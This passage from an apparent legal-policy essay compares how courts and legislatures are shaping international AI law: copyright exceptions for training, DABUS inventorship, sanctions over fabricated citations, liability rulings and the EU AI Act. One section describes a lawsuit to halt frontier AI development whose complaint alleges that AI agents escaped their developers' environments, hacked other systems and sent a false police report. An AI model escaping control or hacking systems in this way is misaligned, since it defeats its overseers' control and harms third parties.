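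The EU has tried to remove the advantage of moving training abroad. Under its AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, wherever they train the models. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out a tension between copyright law, which regulates training where it happens, and the Act, which regulates models available in Europe and tries to extend its reach to their training. In Bradford's terms, the EU is attaching the rule to consumers, who stay in Europe, instead of to training, which can move. The Munich judges held in *Suno* that following the Act is not a defence to a copyright claim.

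Chinese law may also be hard to avoid. DLA Piper thinks a claimant in China may be able to sue over AI training done abroad if Chinese copyright protects the works, and Chinese regulators can act against a model that is available in China and breaks Chinese law.

Moving training to another country also doesn't protect a company from claims over its model's outputs. GEMA could still sue a company that trained and hosted a music model in Japan if the model played a recognisable version of a protected song to users in Munich. The company would have to license the song, filter it out or stop serving Germany.

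## Whether courts converge faster than legislatures

A developer deciding where to train or sell a model has to follow both statutes and court rulings. Speed and agreement need separate measures, because acting early does not necessarily lead to agreement between countries. People who would leave AI mainly to the courts often argue that judges are quicker, since a parliament can spend years negotiating a bill.

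### Measuring speed and agreement

Three figures are enough for a rough comparison:

- the date of the first rule, when a court or legislature anywhere first answers the question;
- the spread time, or how long it then takes until three countries share that answer;
- pairwise agreement, or the share of all pairs of countries that give the same answer.

Three countries is an arbitrary threshold, but few questions about AI have produced rulings in many more.

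Suppose courts in eight countries answer the same question, six with yes and two with no. Eight countries make 28 pairs. The six courts that said yes form 15 matching pairs and the other two form one, so 16 of the 28 pairs agree, or 57%. For n courts, of which y say yes:

agreement = [y(y − 1) + (n − y)(n − y − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

A figure of 57% is only slightly above the 50% that courts would average if each decided by coin toss. Even a four-to-four split gives 43%, because the courts on each side still agree with one another.

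The result also depends on how the researcher words the question. Courts in eight countries have ruled on Stephen Thaler's DABUS applications, and all of them held that a machine cannot be an inventor, so agreement is 100%. But only Germany and Switzerland accepted Thaler himself as the inventor, so on that question 57% of the possible pairs of countries agree. Part of that gap exists only because Thaler asked different courts for different things.

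### What distorts the figures

When there are few rulings, one appeal can sharply change the share of country pairs whose courts agree. At the end of 2021, courts in Britain, the United States and Germany had rejected the AI system DABUS as an inventor, while an Australian judge had accepted it, so three of the six country pairs agreed. Australia's appeal court reversed that judge in April 2022, raising agreement from 50% to 100%.

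Interim rulings cause a similar problem. Leaving them out makes the count more reliable, but it also removes India from any comparison on AI training. Unreported cases and settlements are harder to correct for. If developers settle the cases they expect to lose, the published rulings will look more uniform than the disputes were.

The choice of countries can matter even more. Cullen International's *Global trends in copyright and AI* (December 2025) compared 14 jurisdictions and found that three clearly allowed some AI training on copyrighted works, five prohibited it or did not recognise it, and six were still debating. Among the eight with a position, 13 of 28 pairs agreed, or 46%. Counting the EU's 27 member states separately raises agreement to 74% for the same laws. If the EU counts as one jurisdiction and the six undecided ones are included but treated as agreeing with nobody, agreement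 falls to 14%.

By July 2026, Cullen International's count of permissive jurisdictions had risen to four: the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States (*Global trends in copyright and AI*, 2026). But the United States has no statute on AI training, and its courts apply the general fair use defence instead. The count therefore includes both legislation and court rulings, and cannot show whether legislatures or courts are ahead.

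### Copyright exceptions since 2018

Legislatures began addressing AI training long before courts did. Japan's parliament amended its Copyright Act in May 2018, the EU adopted its copyright directive in April 2019, and Singapore passed a new copyright act in September 2021.

Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, argue that these statutes and American fair use are approaching the same result. They surveyed the United States, Israel, Japan, Britain, the EU, Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates. They describe an emerging international equilibrium in which countries allow AI training without the copyright owner's permission in some circumstances but not in others.

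Sag and Yu's explanation has three parts. The first is that copyright everywhere protects expression, not ideas. A computer that analyses a million novels for patterns does not normally show anyone the novels' sentences, so many legal systems have a reason to treat this copying leniently. Sag and Yu call it "nonexpressive use" and trace the concept to disputes about reverse engineering and search engines. The second part is global competition in AI. The third is a "race to the middle", in which countries that reform their laws tend to avoid both a complete ban and complete permission.

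Other research supports the claim about competition. In *Control and Compensation*, de la Durantaye (2024) found that lawmakers had repeatedly cited other countries' laws to argue for or against change. Legislatures can therefore copy and react to one another much as courts do, and they have an extra motive, which they can state openly, of attracting developers.

However, the equilibrium is broad enough to include both a country that allows only non-commercial research and one that lets any company train on anything it can lawfully read. FAI's *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (2025), an essay from an American think tank, compared the EU, the United States, Japan and China and found that they agreed on having some exception but differed on the mechanism. The three mining statutes also share an exception but differ in how it works. Only the EU's has an opt-out, which is probably the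 feature that matters most to a publisher.

Rosati (2025) points out in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* that most countries have passed no new law on the subject, and she calls licensing an "inescapable" prospect in her title. Sag and Yu's list also over-represents places that have an AI industry or hope to build one. Cullen's 14 jurisdictions, which include Australia, Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa, show much less agreement.

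Copyright owners object that the exceptions may be unlawful. The Copyright Alliance's *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals* argues that a broad exception for AI training fails the three-step test in the Berne Convention and in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, because permission to copy almost everything cannot be a "special case". Bersh, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, thinks the EU breached the Berne Convention by requiring authors to opt out. If these critics are right, several legislatures have made the same mistake. Advocate General Szpunar saw no such conflict in *Like Company*, and no World Trade Organization panel has ruled on the question.

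Sag and Yu list developments that could upset the equilibrium, including American lawsuits, licensing deals and the EU's AI Act. Events in Britain now look like another. The government consulted on a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Kochetkov (2025), in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, reports that only 3% of more than 11,500 responses supported this option, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion as a poll would. According to Stephens in *Copyright and AI Training*, developers did not support the plan either, because they disliked its transparency rules and wanted a broader exception. The government has since reconsidered the plan.

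### General AI laws

Laws that cover AI in general have taken longer than the copyright exceptions. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The Act's bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025.

The strictest part covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. They published the first standard only in October 2026.

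Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 as part of an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval on 29 June, about a month before the original deadline. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline does not change. If the new dates hold, the Act will take full effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed it.

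South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea's general AI law took effect before the EU's high-risk rules, although the EU had started legislating earlier.

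The EU also abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission put forward in September 2022 to help people who must prove that a company was at fault. It would have let courts order the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The new Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day as the AI Liability Directive, did pass. It updated a law that member states had shared since 1985, whereas the failed proposal would have intervened in national rules on fault, which differ much more.

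### Comparing the four questions

This comparison uses only the dates and outcomes of rulings and statutes:

| Question | Courts: first rule; spread | Legislatures: first rule; spread | Faster | More agreement | More durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a machine be an inventor? | Sep 2020; 14 months | No new statute | Courts | Courts | Courts |
| May developers train on copyrighted works? | Sep 2024; 22 months | May 2018; 40 months | Legislatures started first; courts spread faster | Neither clearly | Legislatures |
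| Must lawyers check AI citations? | Jun 2023; about 19 months | None known | Courts | Courts | Courts |
| Who is liable for AI's statements and harm? | Feb 2024; not yet three countries | Oct 2024; 27 countries at once | Courts, narrowly | Legislatures | Too early to say |

By November 2021, British, American and German courts had all ruled that an AI cannot be an inventor. An Australian ruling in Thaler's favour was overturned in less than nine months, and no court in the eight countries has since disagreed with the majority. None of their legislatures is known to have changed the definition of an inventor in response. But the judges were applying existing patent statutes, so earlier legislatures deserve part of the credit for the speed and the agreement.

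The comparison is more complicated for AI training. Japan legislated more than six years before the Hamburg court ruled on LAION's dataset in September 2024. Courts took 22 months from that ruling to reach a third country, if the provisional Delhi ruling counts, while legislatures had taken 40 months from Japan's law. Legislatures would look much faster if EU members were counted separately, because one directive covered them all in 2019, although they had until June 2021 to write it into national law.

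Courts agree that training AI without permission can be lawful, but they disagree about when. LAION, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in Delhi each persuaded a court that an exception covered their copying, while ROSS failed to do so, as did OpenAI and Suno in Munich. With a four-to-three split, 43% of the possible pairs of rulings agree, the lowest share that seven yes-or-no rulings can produce. This is close to the 46% agreement among Cullen's jurisdictions, but the similarity means little because that figure compares national laws rather than rulings about particular companies. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) describes a modest consensus in which countries seem to agree that generative AI training should not be made impossible.

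The legislation on training has lasted better than the court rulings. Japan, the EU and Singapore have kept their exceptions, while the Delhi ruling and both Munich rulings could still change on appeal. A settlement prevented any appeal in *Bartz*.

Courts converged most on fabricated citations. Judges in six countries held lawyers responsible for them between June 2023 and late 2025, so all 15 pairs of countries agree, and no later court is known to have rejected the duty. The consequences varied more. In the leading cases, courts in three countries made lawyers pay and courts in the other three referred them to regulators, so 6 of the 15 pairs (40%) agree. Parliaments had little reason to intervene, because judges control their own proceedings and lawyers already had professional duties.

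On liability, the Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* ruled eight months before the EU adopted its Product Liability Directive. Of seven rulings on false statements by chatbots or AI summaries, four held the company responsible (British Columbia, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich) and three did not (Georgia, Berlin and Hangzhou). The EU's legislature produced more agreement by giving 27 countries one text, but the directive covers a different set of claims. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have come closer to covering the disputes that courts have been deciding.

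### How courts and legislatures affect each other

Treating courts and legislatures as competitors is somewhat artificial, because both can shape the same rule. When German judges decide whether text and data mining includes AI training, they are interpreting a rule that the EU's legislature wrote in 2019. German developers got their present rule from both institutions, and it took at least five years. Japan's statute is older still, but *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* describes its scope as debated and far from clear. A legislature can therefore pass a law long before anyone knows how it applies.

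Legislatures can also override courts, and India may provide an example. In December 2025, a committee led by the country's industry department completed a working paper on AI and copyright that proposed a mandatory blanket licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed but would have to pay royalties set under a statute. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, notes that the paper did not settle whether fair dealing already covered training. In July 2026, Justice Bansal provisionally held that fair dealing covered OpenAI's training.

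Bansal also wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources. This is a good argument against making developers negotiate with every publisher, but a weaker one against the committee's plan, because a blanket licence would spare developers those negotiations, though they would still have to pay. Bansal was interpreting the current Copyright Act, which Parliament remains free to change.

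Parliament does not seem close to legislating on AI training. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but it was still not ready in October (Hindustan Times, *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026). The delay began five months before Bansal's ruling, so the ruling cannot have caused it, though it may have reduced the pressure to legislate. For now, his interim order is the closest thing India has to a rule on AI training.

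The US government has tried to influence the courts. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, shortly before Judge Sidney Stein was to consider whether he could decide the main issues without a trial. Federal law lets the department file such statements without permission, and the judge is free to ignore them (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*).

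The document reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) says that training a language model on text is fair use, and it treats training separately from any infringing answers the model later gives. It also argues, more on policy than on copyright grounds, that licence fees would leave the market to the largest technology companies, subsidise old media organisations, and handicap American developers against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property.

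The department also rejected market dilution, the theory Judge Chhabria discussed in *Kadrey*. The US Copyright Office had supported that theory in a May 2025 report, so two parts of the same government have given courts opposite advice. Sag, a scholar, broadly agrees with the department, but he has also filed his own brief in the OpenAI litigation.

The Justice Department's statement also mentions the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026. These encourage Congress to consider collective licensing by copyright owners, but suggest that it should not legislate on when a licence is required. The administration thus wants courts to decide that question, while telling them what the answer should be. Judges in the DABUS cases, by contrast, applied the existing statute and left any change of policy to the legislature. If courts and legislatures defer to each other on the same issue,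 an old statute can remain in force for a long time without anyone defending it on its merits.

Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts the department's filing with Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, which cites fair competition as the reason to apply the Act's copyright duties to models trained abroad. Both governments are responding to competition, which Sag and Yu count as a cause of convergence. Here it seems to be pushing the two apart, because the American government sees licensing as a handicap while the EU wants foreign developers to follow its rules.

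### Where legislatures moved first

Automated decisions, like AI training, are an exception to the idea that courts move faster than legislatures. The EU adopted the GDPR's protection against fully automated decisions in 2016, and the law it replaced had contained a similar rule since 1995. The Court of Justice did not apply the GDPR rule to credit scores until *SCHUFA* in December 2023, and it could do so only after a German court referred the question.

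Legislatures can also move quickly when politicians agree that something is wrong. In June 2026, five months after the complaints about Grok's sexualised images, the EU's legislators approved a ban on "nudifier" apps. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced the ban together with the delay to the high-risk rules. The ban applied from 2 December, about 11 months after the complaints. The legislators moved this fast partly because they added the ban to a bill already under way.

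These cases suggest only that courts are quicker when existing law already contains most of the answer. A judge faced with an invented citation needed no new power to punish the lawyer, and a patent judge could interpret the word "inventor" in existing law. Legislatures are quicker when the answer requires a new permission or prohibition, since they do not have to wait for someone to sue. Four questions are too few to establish this firmly, and their wording affects the result. For example, "Who is liable for AI's statements and harm?" covers several legal claims, and splitting it up would probably favor courts on defamation and legislatures on product safety.

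## What court-made rules can and cannot do for international AI governance

A national court cannot legislate for other countries. Its rule becomes international only if foreign courts, legislatures or companies adopt it. Even so, there is a reasonable case for treating courts as a source of international norms.

### The case for courts

Judges usually have to decide the disputes that reach them. Under article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to rule because the law is silent or unclear can face prosecution. Governments negotiating a treaty, by contrast, can leave out whatever they disagree about. Assunção argues that courts and administrative bodies are already setting de facto rules for AI, including in countries with little or no legislation on it.

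Judges also explain their decisions, so a foreign court can examine an argument before adopting it. Courts can correct errors fairly easily. Australia's appeal court soon reversed the ruling in favour of DABUS, whereas amending a treaty generally requires the consent of the countries that joined it. Courts can borrow from each other without their governments' involvement, so a South African judge could adopt parts of the English ruling in *Ayinde* within weeks.

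These advantages are smaller in practice. A judge can dismiss a claim without deciding the hard question, and if the parties settle, the court gives no reasons. Nobody corrects a mistaken ruling unless a party pays for an appeal.

### The case against

Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm. As Yu and Hutson note, a negligence claim normally requires actual injury, so a near miss gives nobody grounds to sue. Common-law judges can forbid conduct that threatens harm, but they usually want proof that the harm is likely and imminent. Such proof is hard to provide when experts disagree about how probable the risk is.

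Courts also depend on people who can afford to sue. This matters less in the United States than one might expect. Yu and Hutson found individuals as claimants in 150 court opinions and companies in 138, excluding opinions about AI in legal proceedings. But 37 of the 150 were class actions, which let many people share the cost of one lawsuit, and many countries don't have class action rules as generous.

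A claimant must then fit the harm into a category the law recognises. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of terrorist attacks argued that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had promoted the attackers' propaganda. The appeal court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never decided whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks.

Finally, judges have few technical staff. A regulator can hire engineers and test a model before its release, while a judge mostly has to choose between the parties' experts. The two amici whom the Delhi High Court appointed in ANI's case were both lawyers. Courts could bring in technical experts, as India's National Green Tribunal does by having scientists sit beside judges in environmental cases.

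### What reaches the American federal courts

Yu and Hutson's study gives the best evidence of how much these limits matter. They began with an existing list of policy problems that AI might cause, then revised it as they read cases. One of its categories, safety and certification, had to go because they found no litigation about it. They ended up with seven topics for their 559 opinions:

| Topic | Opinions | Example |
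|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | A litigant files AI-generated documents |
| Intellectual property | 135 | Music publishers sue over training on lyrics |
| Consumer protection | 86 | A company exaggerates what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | A dating app allegedly scans faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | A railway allegedly relies on AI monitoring instead of fences |
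| Justice and equity | 22 | Hiring software allegedly rejects older applicants |
| Anti-competition | 18 | A maker of police body cameras buys a rival |

They compared these opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in March 2026. Of nearly 1,000 incidents, 261 concerned safety failures and limitations of AI systems, and 84 concerned disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale. Neither group clearly matched any of the court topics. Conversely, intellectual property was a court topic, but only two incidents were even loosely related to it.

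Discrimination accounted for 147 of the incidents, or about 15%, but only 22 of the opinions, or 4%. Part of this gap comes from the 217 opinions about legal proceedings, most of which concern court filings rather than harm to the public. Without them, discrimination's share of the opinions rises to 6%. The gap is still large, and Yu and Hutson suggest a reason: some American discrimination claims require proof of intent, which is very difficult to find in an opaque algorithm.

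The study can't measure what proportion of AI harm goes to court. The incident database relies largely on news reports, and a single researcher matched its categories to the legal ones. The sample also leaves out settlements, pending complaints without an opinion, and all state court cases. Many injury claims against chatbot developers are in state courts, so the lack of safety cases in the sample may partly reflect where the researchers looked.

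Other countries probably have gaps too, since their courts also require a recognised claim and a suitable claimant, but the gaps may differ. European discrimination law covers rules that unintentionally disadvantage a group, and European data protection authorities can act without a lawsuit. A country that borrowed mainly from American rulings would get plenty of law on copyright and false advertising but very little on unsafe systems.

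### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more capable AI. The case tests whether a court can deal with a catastrophe that has not happened.

Much of the argument relies on alleged past events. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It also alleges that agents broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint quotes AI developers' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly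 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful under it if it breaks some other law, so the statute depends heavily on rules that already exist. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the non-profits call unlawful:

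- AI systems that recursively improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The claim about hacking fits existing law best. The claim against developing superintelligence has to rely much more on public nuisance, a doctrine about serious interference with the public's health, safety or property.

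The non-profits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would bar them from letting AI independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems. As of mid-November, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled.

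The non-profits must first show that they are entitled to sue. The statute requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the practice. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the non-profits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view for federal courts in 2024, which may help explain why this suit is in state court.

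The orders will be harder to justify. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of control problems substantial, but objects that not fully understanding a system is different from being unable to control it. Aircraft and medicines are not perfectly predictable either. California judges can also refuse to apply the statute if doing so would require them to settle complicated economic policy. A judge who granted the first order would have to keep deciding whether each new model was "more capable" than the old ones, which is difficult because a model can improve at mathematics while getting worse at something else.

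Governments have asked for similar orders. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida wants a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but the heads of several AI companies had endorsed a slowdown earlier that month.

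That slowdown also led to an antitrust lawsuit by people who pay for chatbots, described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. The two suits don't strictly contradict each other, since a court could restrain each company without approving any agreement between them. But together they show that separate lawsuits are a poor way to handle this problem. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, and neither court can grant the industry a general one.

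Even a complete victory in San Francisco would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Foreign courts would also have trouble borrowing a ruling based on California's statute. They could more easily borrow reasoning about public nuisance, which exists in England, India and Canada.

### Why the Urgenda ruling spread

Climate litigation shows that courts can act on a danger that is global and mostly in the future, and that other courts may follow. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued its government for doing too little to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the state to cut them to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

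Foreign judges took up the Dutch *Urgenda* climate litigation. New Zealand's High Court discussed the first Dutch judgment in 2017 when it decided that courts could review climate policy. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court cited the Dutch Supreme Court for the point that a state cannot use other countries' emissions as an excuse, though it based its decision on the German constitution. A Belgian appeal court went further in 2023 and ordered a 55% cut in emissions by 2030. Norway's Supreme Court, however, distinguished *Urgenda* in 2020 because the Norwegian case concerned oil licences rather than a national target.

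In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland's weak climate policy had violated the right to private and family life. The court surveyed national rulings, including the Dutch Supreme Court's judgment in *Urgenda* a little over four years earlier. Its decision made a related duty part of the case law on a treaty that covers 46 countries.

Several things that helped are missing in frontier AI cases. The European judges shared a treaty and had numbers to work from. The Dutch courts took their 25% from a range that the UN's climate science panel had published and governments had repeatedly acknowledged in negotiations. The *International AI Safety Report*, the nearest equivalent for AI, summarises research but sets no limit on what companies may build. *Urgenda* was also a claim against a state. When Dutch campaigners sued the oil company Shell, they won an order in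 2021 for a 45% cut in emissions, but an appeal court overturned it in 2024 because it found no agreed percentage for a single company. The San Francisco non-profits face a similar problem.

Government use of AI is a more promising area for rulings to spread in this way. In 2020 the court in The Hague that had first ruled for Urgenda relied on the same right to private life to strike down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that looked for likely welfare fraud. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find a peaceful protester. Judges elsewhere in Europe can apply that reasoning without inventing a new standard.

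### Whose rulings get cited

Nobody has counted foreign citations across AI cases, but two judgments already described hint at the pattern. Justice Bansal used 14 foreign rulings in his copyright analysis, seven of them American. The appendix to *Ayinde* also described 14 foreign rulings, nine of them American. None of these 28 rulings came from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

The United States leads because it has the most AI lawsuits and many of the largest developers, and because its courts publish long opinions in English. Rulings from England's courts benefit from old ties between common-law countries. The EU's Court of Justice has a different kind of influence. Its rulings bind national courts in 27 countries, and many countries outside the EU have data protection laws that resemble the GDPR.

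Foreign courts also borrow from Indian judges, who have mostly appeared here as borrowers. In 2019 Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down a compulsory national identity system and drew heavily on Justice Chandrachud's dissent in the Indian Supreme Court's case about Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. The majority in India had rejected his view, so Jamaica's judges were clearly persuaded by his argument rather than deferring to the court's decision. The ruling on OpenAI could similarly persuade courts in countries with fair dealing statutes. Chinese courts have decided some AI questions earlier than almost anyone, yet no foreign judgment is known to rely on *Li v Liu* or the Ultraman cases. Language is an obstacle, and China's courts have published far fewer judgments online since 2021.

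Poorer countries may therefore adopt rules that suit other countries better. A ruling that allows AI training benefits a country with developers, and one that requires licences benefits a country with large publishers and working collecting societies. A country with neither may gain little from either rule. Even the duty to check citations depends on access to judgments. The judges in *Ayinde* could point lawyers to a free national database, but compliance costs more in a country where most judgments are available only by subscription.

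An imported rule can still serve local people well. Kenya modelled its data protection act largely on the GDPR, and in 2025 its High Court used the act to order Worldcoin, a company that scans irises to prove its users are human, to delete Kenyans' biometric data. Borrowing is riskier when a judge with a heavy caseload copies a foreign conclusion without checking whether the conditions it assumes hold locally.

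### Courts beside the convention, the Paris Call and the UN

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI in general. Countries that ratify it must assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must provide remedies for human rights violations. It leaves them considerable freedom in how they regulate private companies, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use. It therefore would mostly not cover the training that the San Francisco suit seeks to stop. The United States and several Latin American countries joined the negotiations, but China, India and every African country were absent.

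The convention has no court of its own, and parties are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. National judges will decide what practical effect many of its promises have for individuals. The convention could also give those judges some shared wording, of the kind that helped *Urgenda* spread.

Companies and governments have also made promises without a treaty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but, as EconoTimes notes, has no mandatory timeline or sanction. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) describes a similar weakness in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the call on 9 November. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate"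 and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Courts could make such soft law more consequential. If a company promised outside testing and then skipped it, an injured claimant could use the promise as evidence of what a careful developer does. If the company had advertised the testing, the claimant might also allege deception. But lawyers will anticipate such claims and advise companies to promise less, and commitments qualified by "where appropriate" are already easy to defend.

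On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Only governments could agree on common risk limits or cross-border inspections. Courts could then interpret the limits and order companies to respect them. A year is very short for such an agreement, and judges will keep deciding cases in the meantime.

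One proposal would connect courts with these efforts through a shared database of AI rulings. The UN's trade law commission has run one for its own treaties and model laws since 1988, with correspondents in member countries who summarise national decisions. A French and a Chinese ruling on the same article are fairly easy to compare because they apply a common text. AI rulings apply different statutes, so a bare list of winners and losers would mislead judges. Each entry should give the statute, the stage of the case, any appeal and the evidence about the model, including whether testers had switched off web search.

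The entry should also name the earlier rulings the court relied on. A good database will make it easier for courts to copy each other, and without this record a judge could mistake an information cascade for independent agreement. Assunção's dataset would be a useful starting point. The convention's parties have agreed to exchange information on legal developments and could pay for translations.

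Judges could share details that summaries leave out by talking to each other directly. In child abduction cases, countries already name judges to an international network linked to the Hague Conference, and these judges can contact one another about procedure and foreign law. In a similar network for AI cases, judges could explain how a court tested for memorisation or what a disclosure order cost. They shouldn't discuss how to decide a pending case, because the parties would not hear the discussion and could not respond to it. The network would also need public money, because the companies most willing to pay for judges' training in AI are likely to be defendants in their courts. Judges from poorer countries should help choose the subjects.
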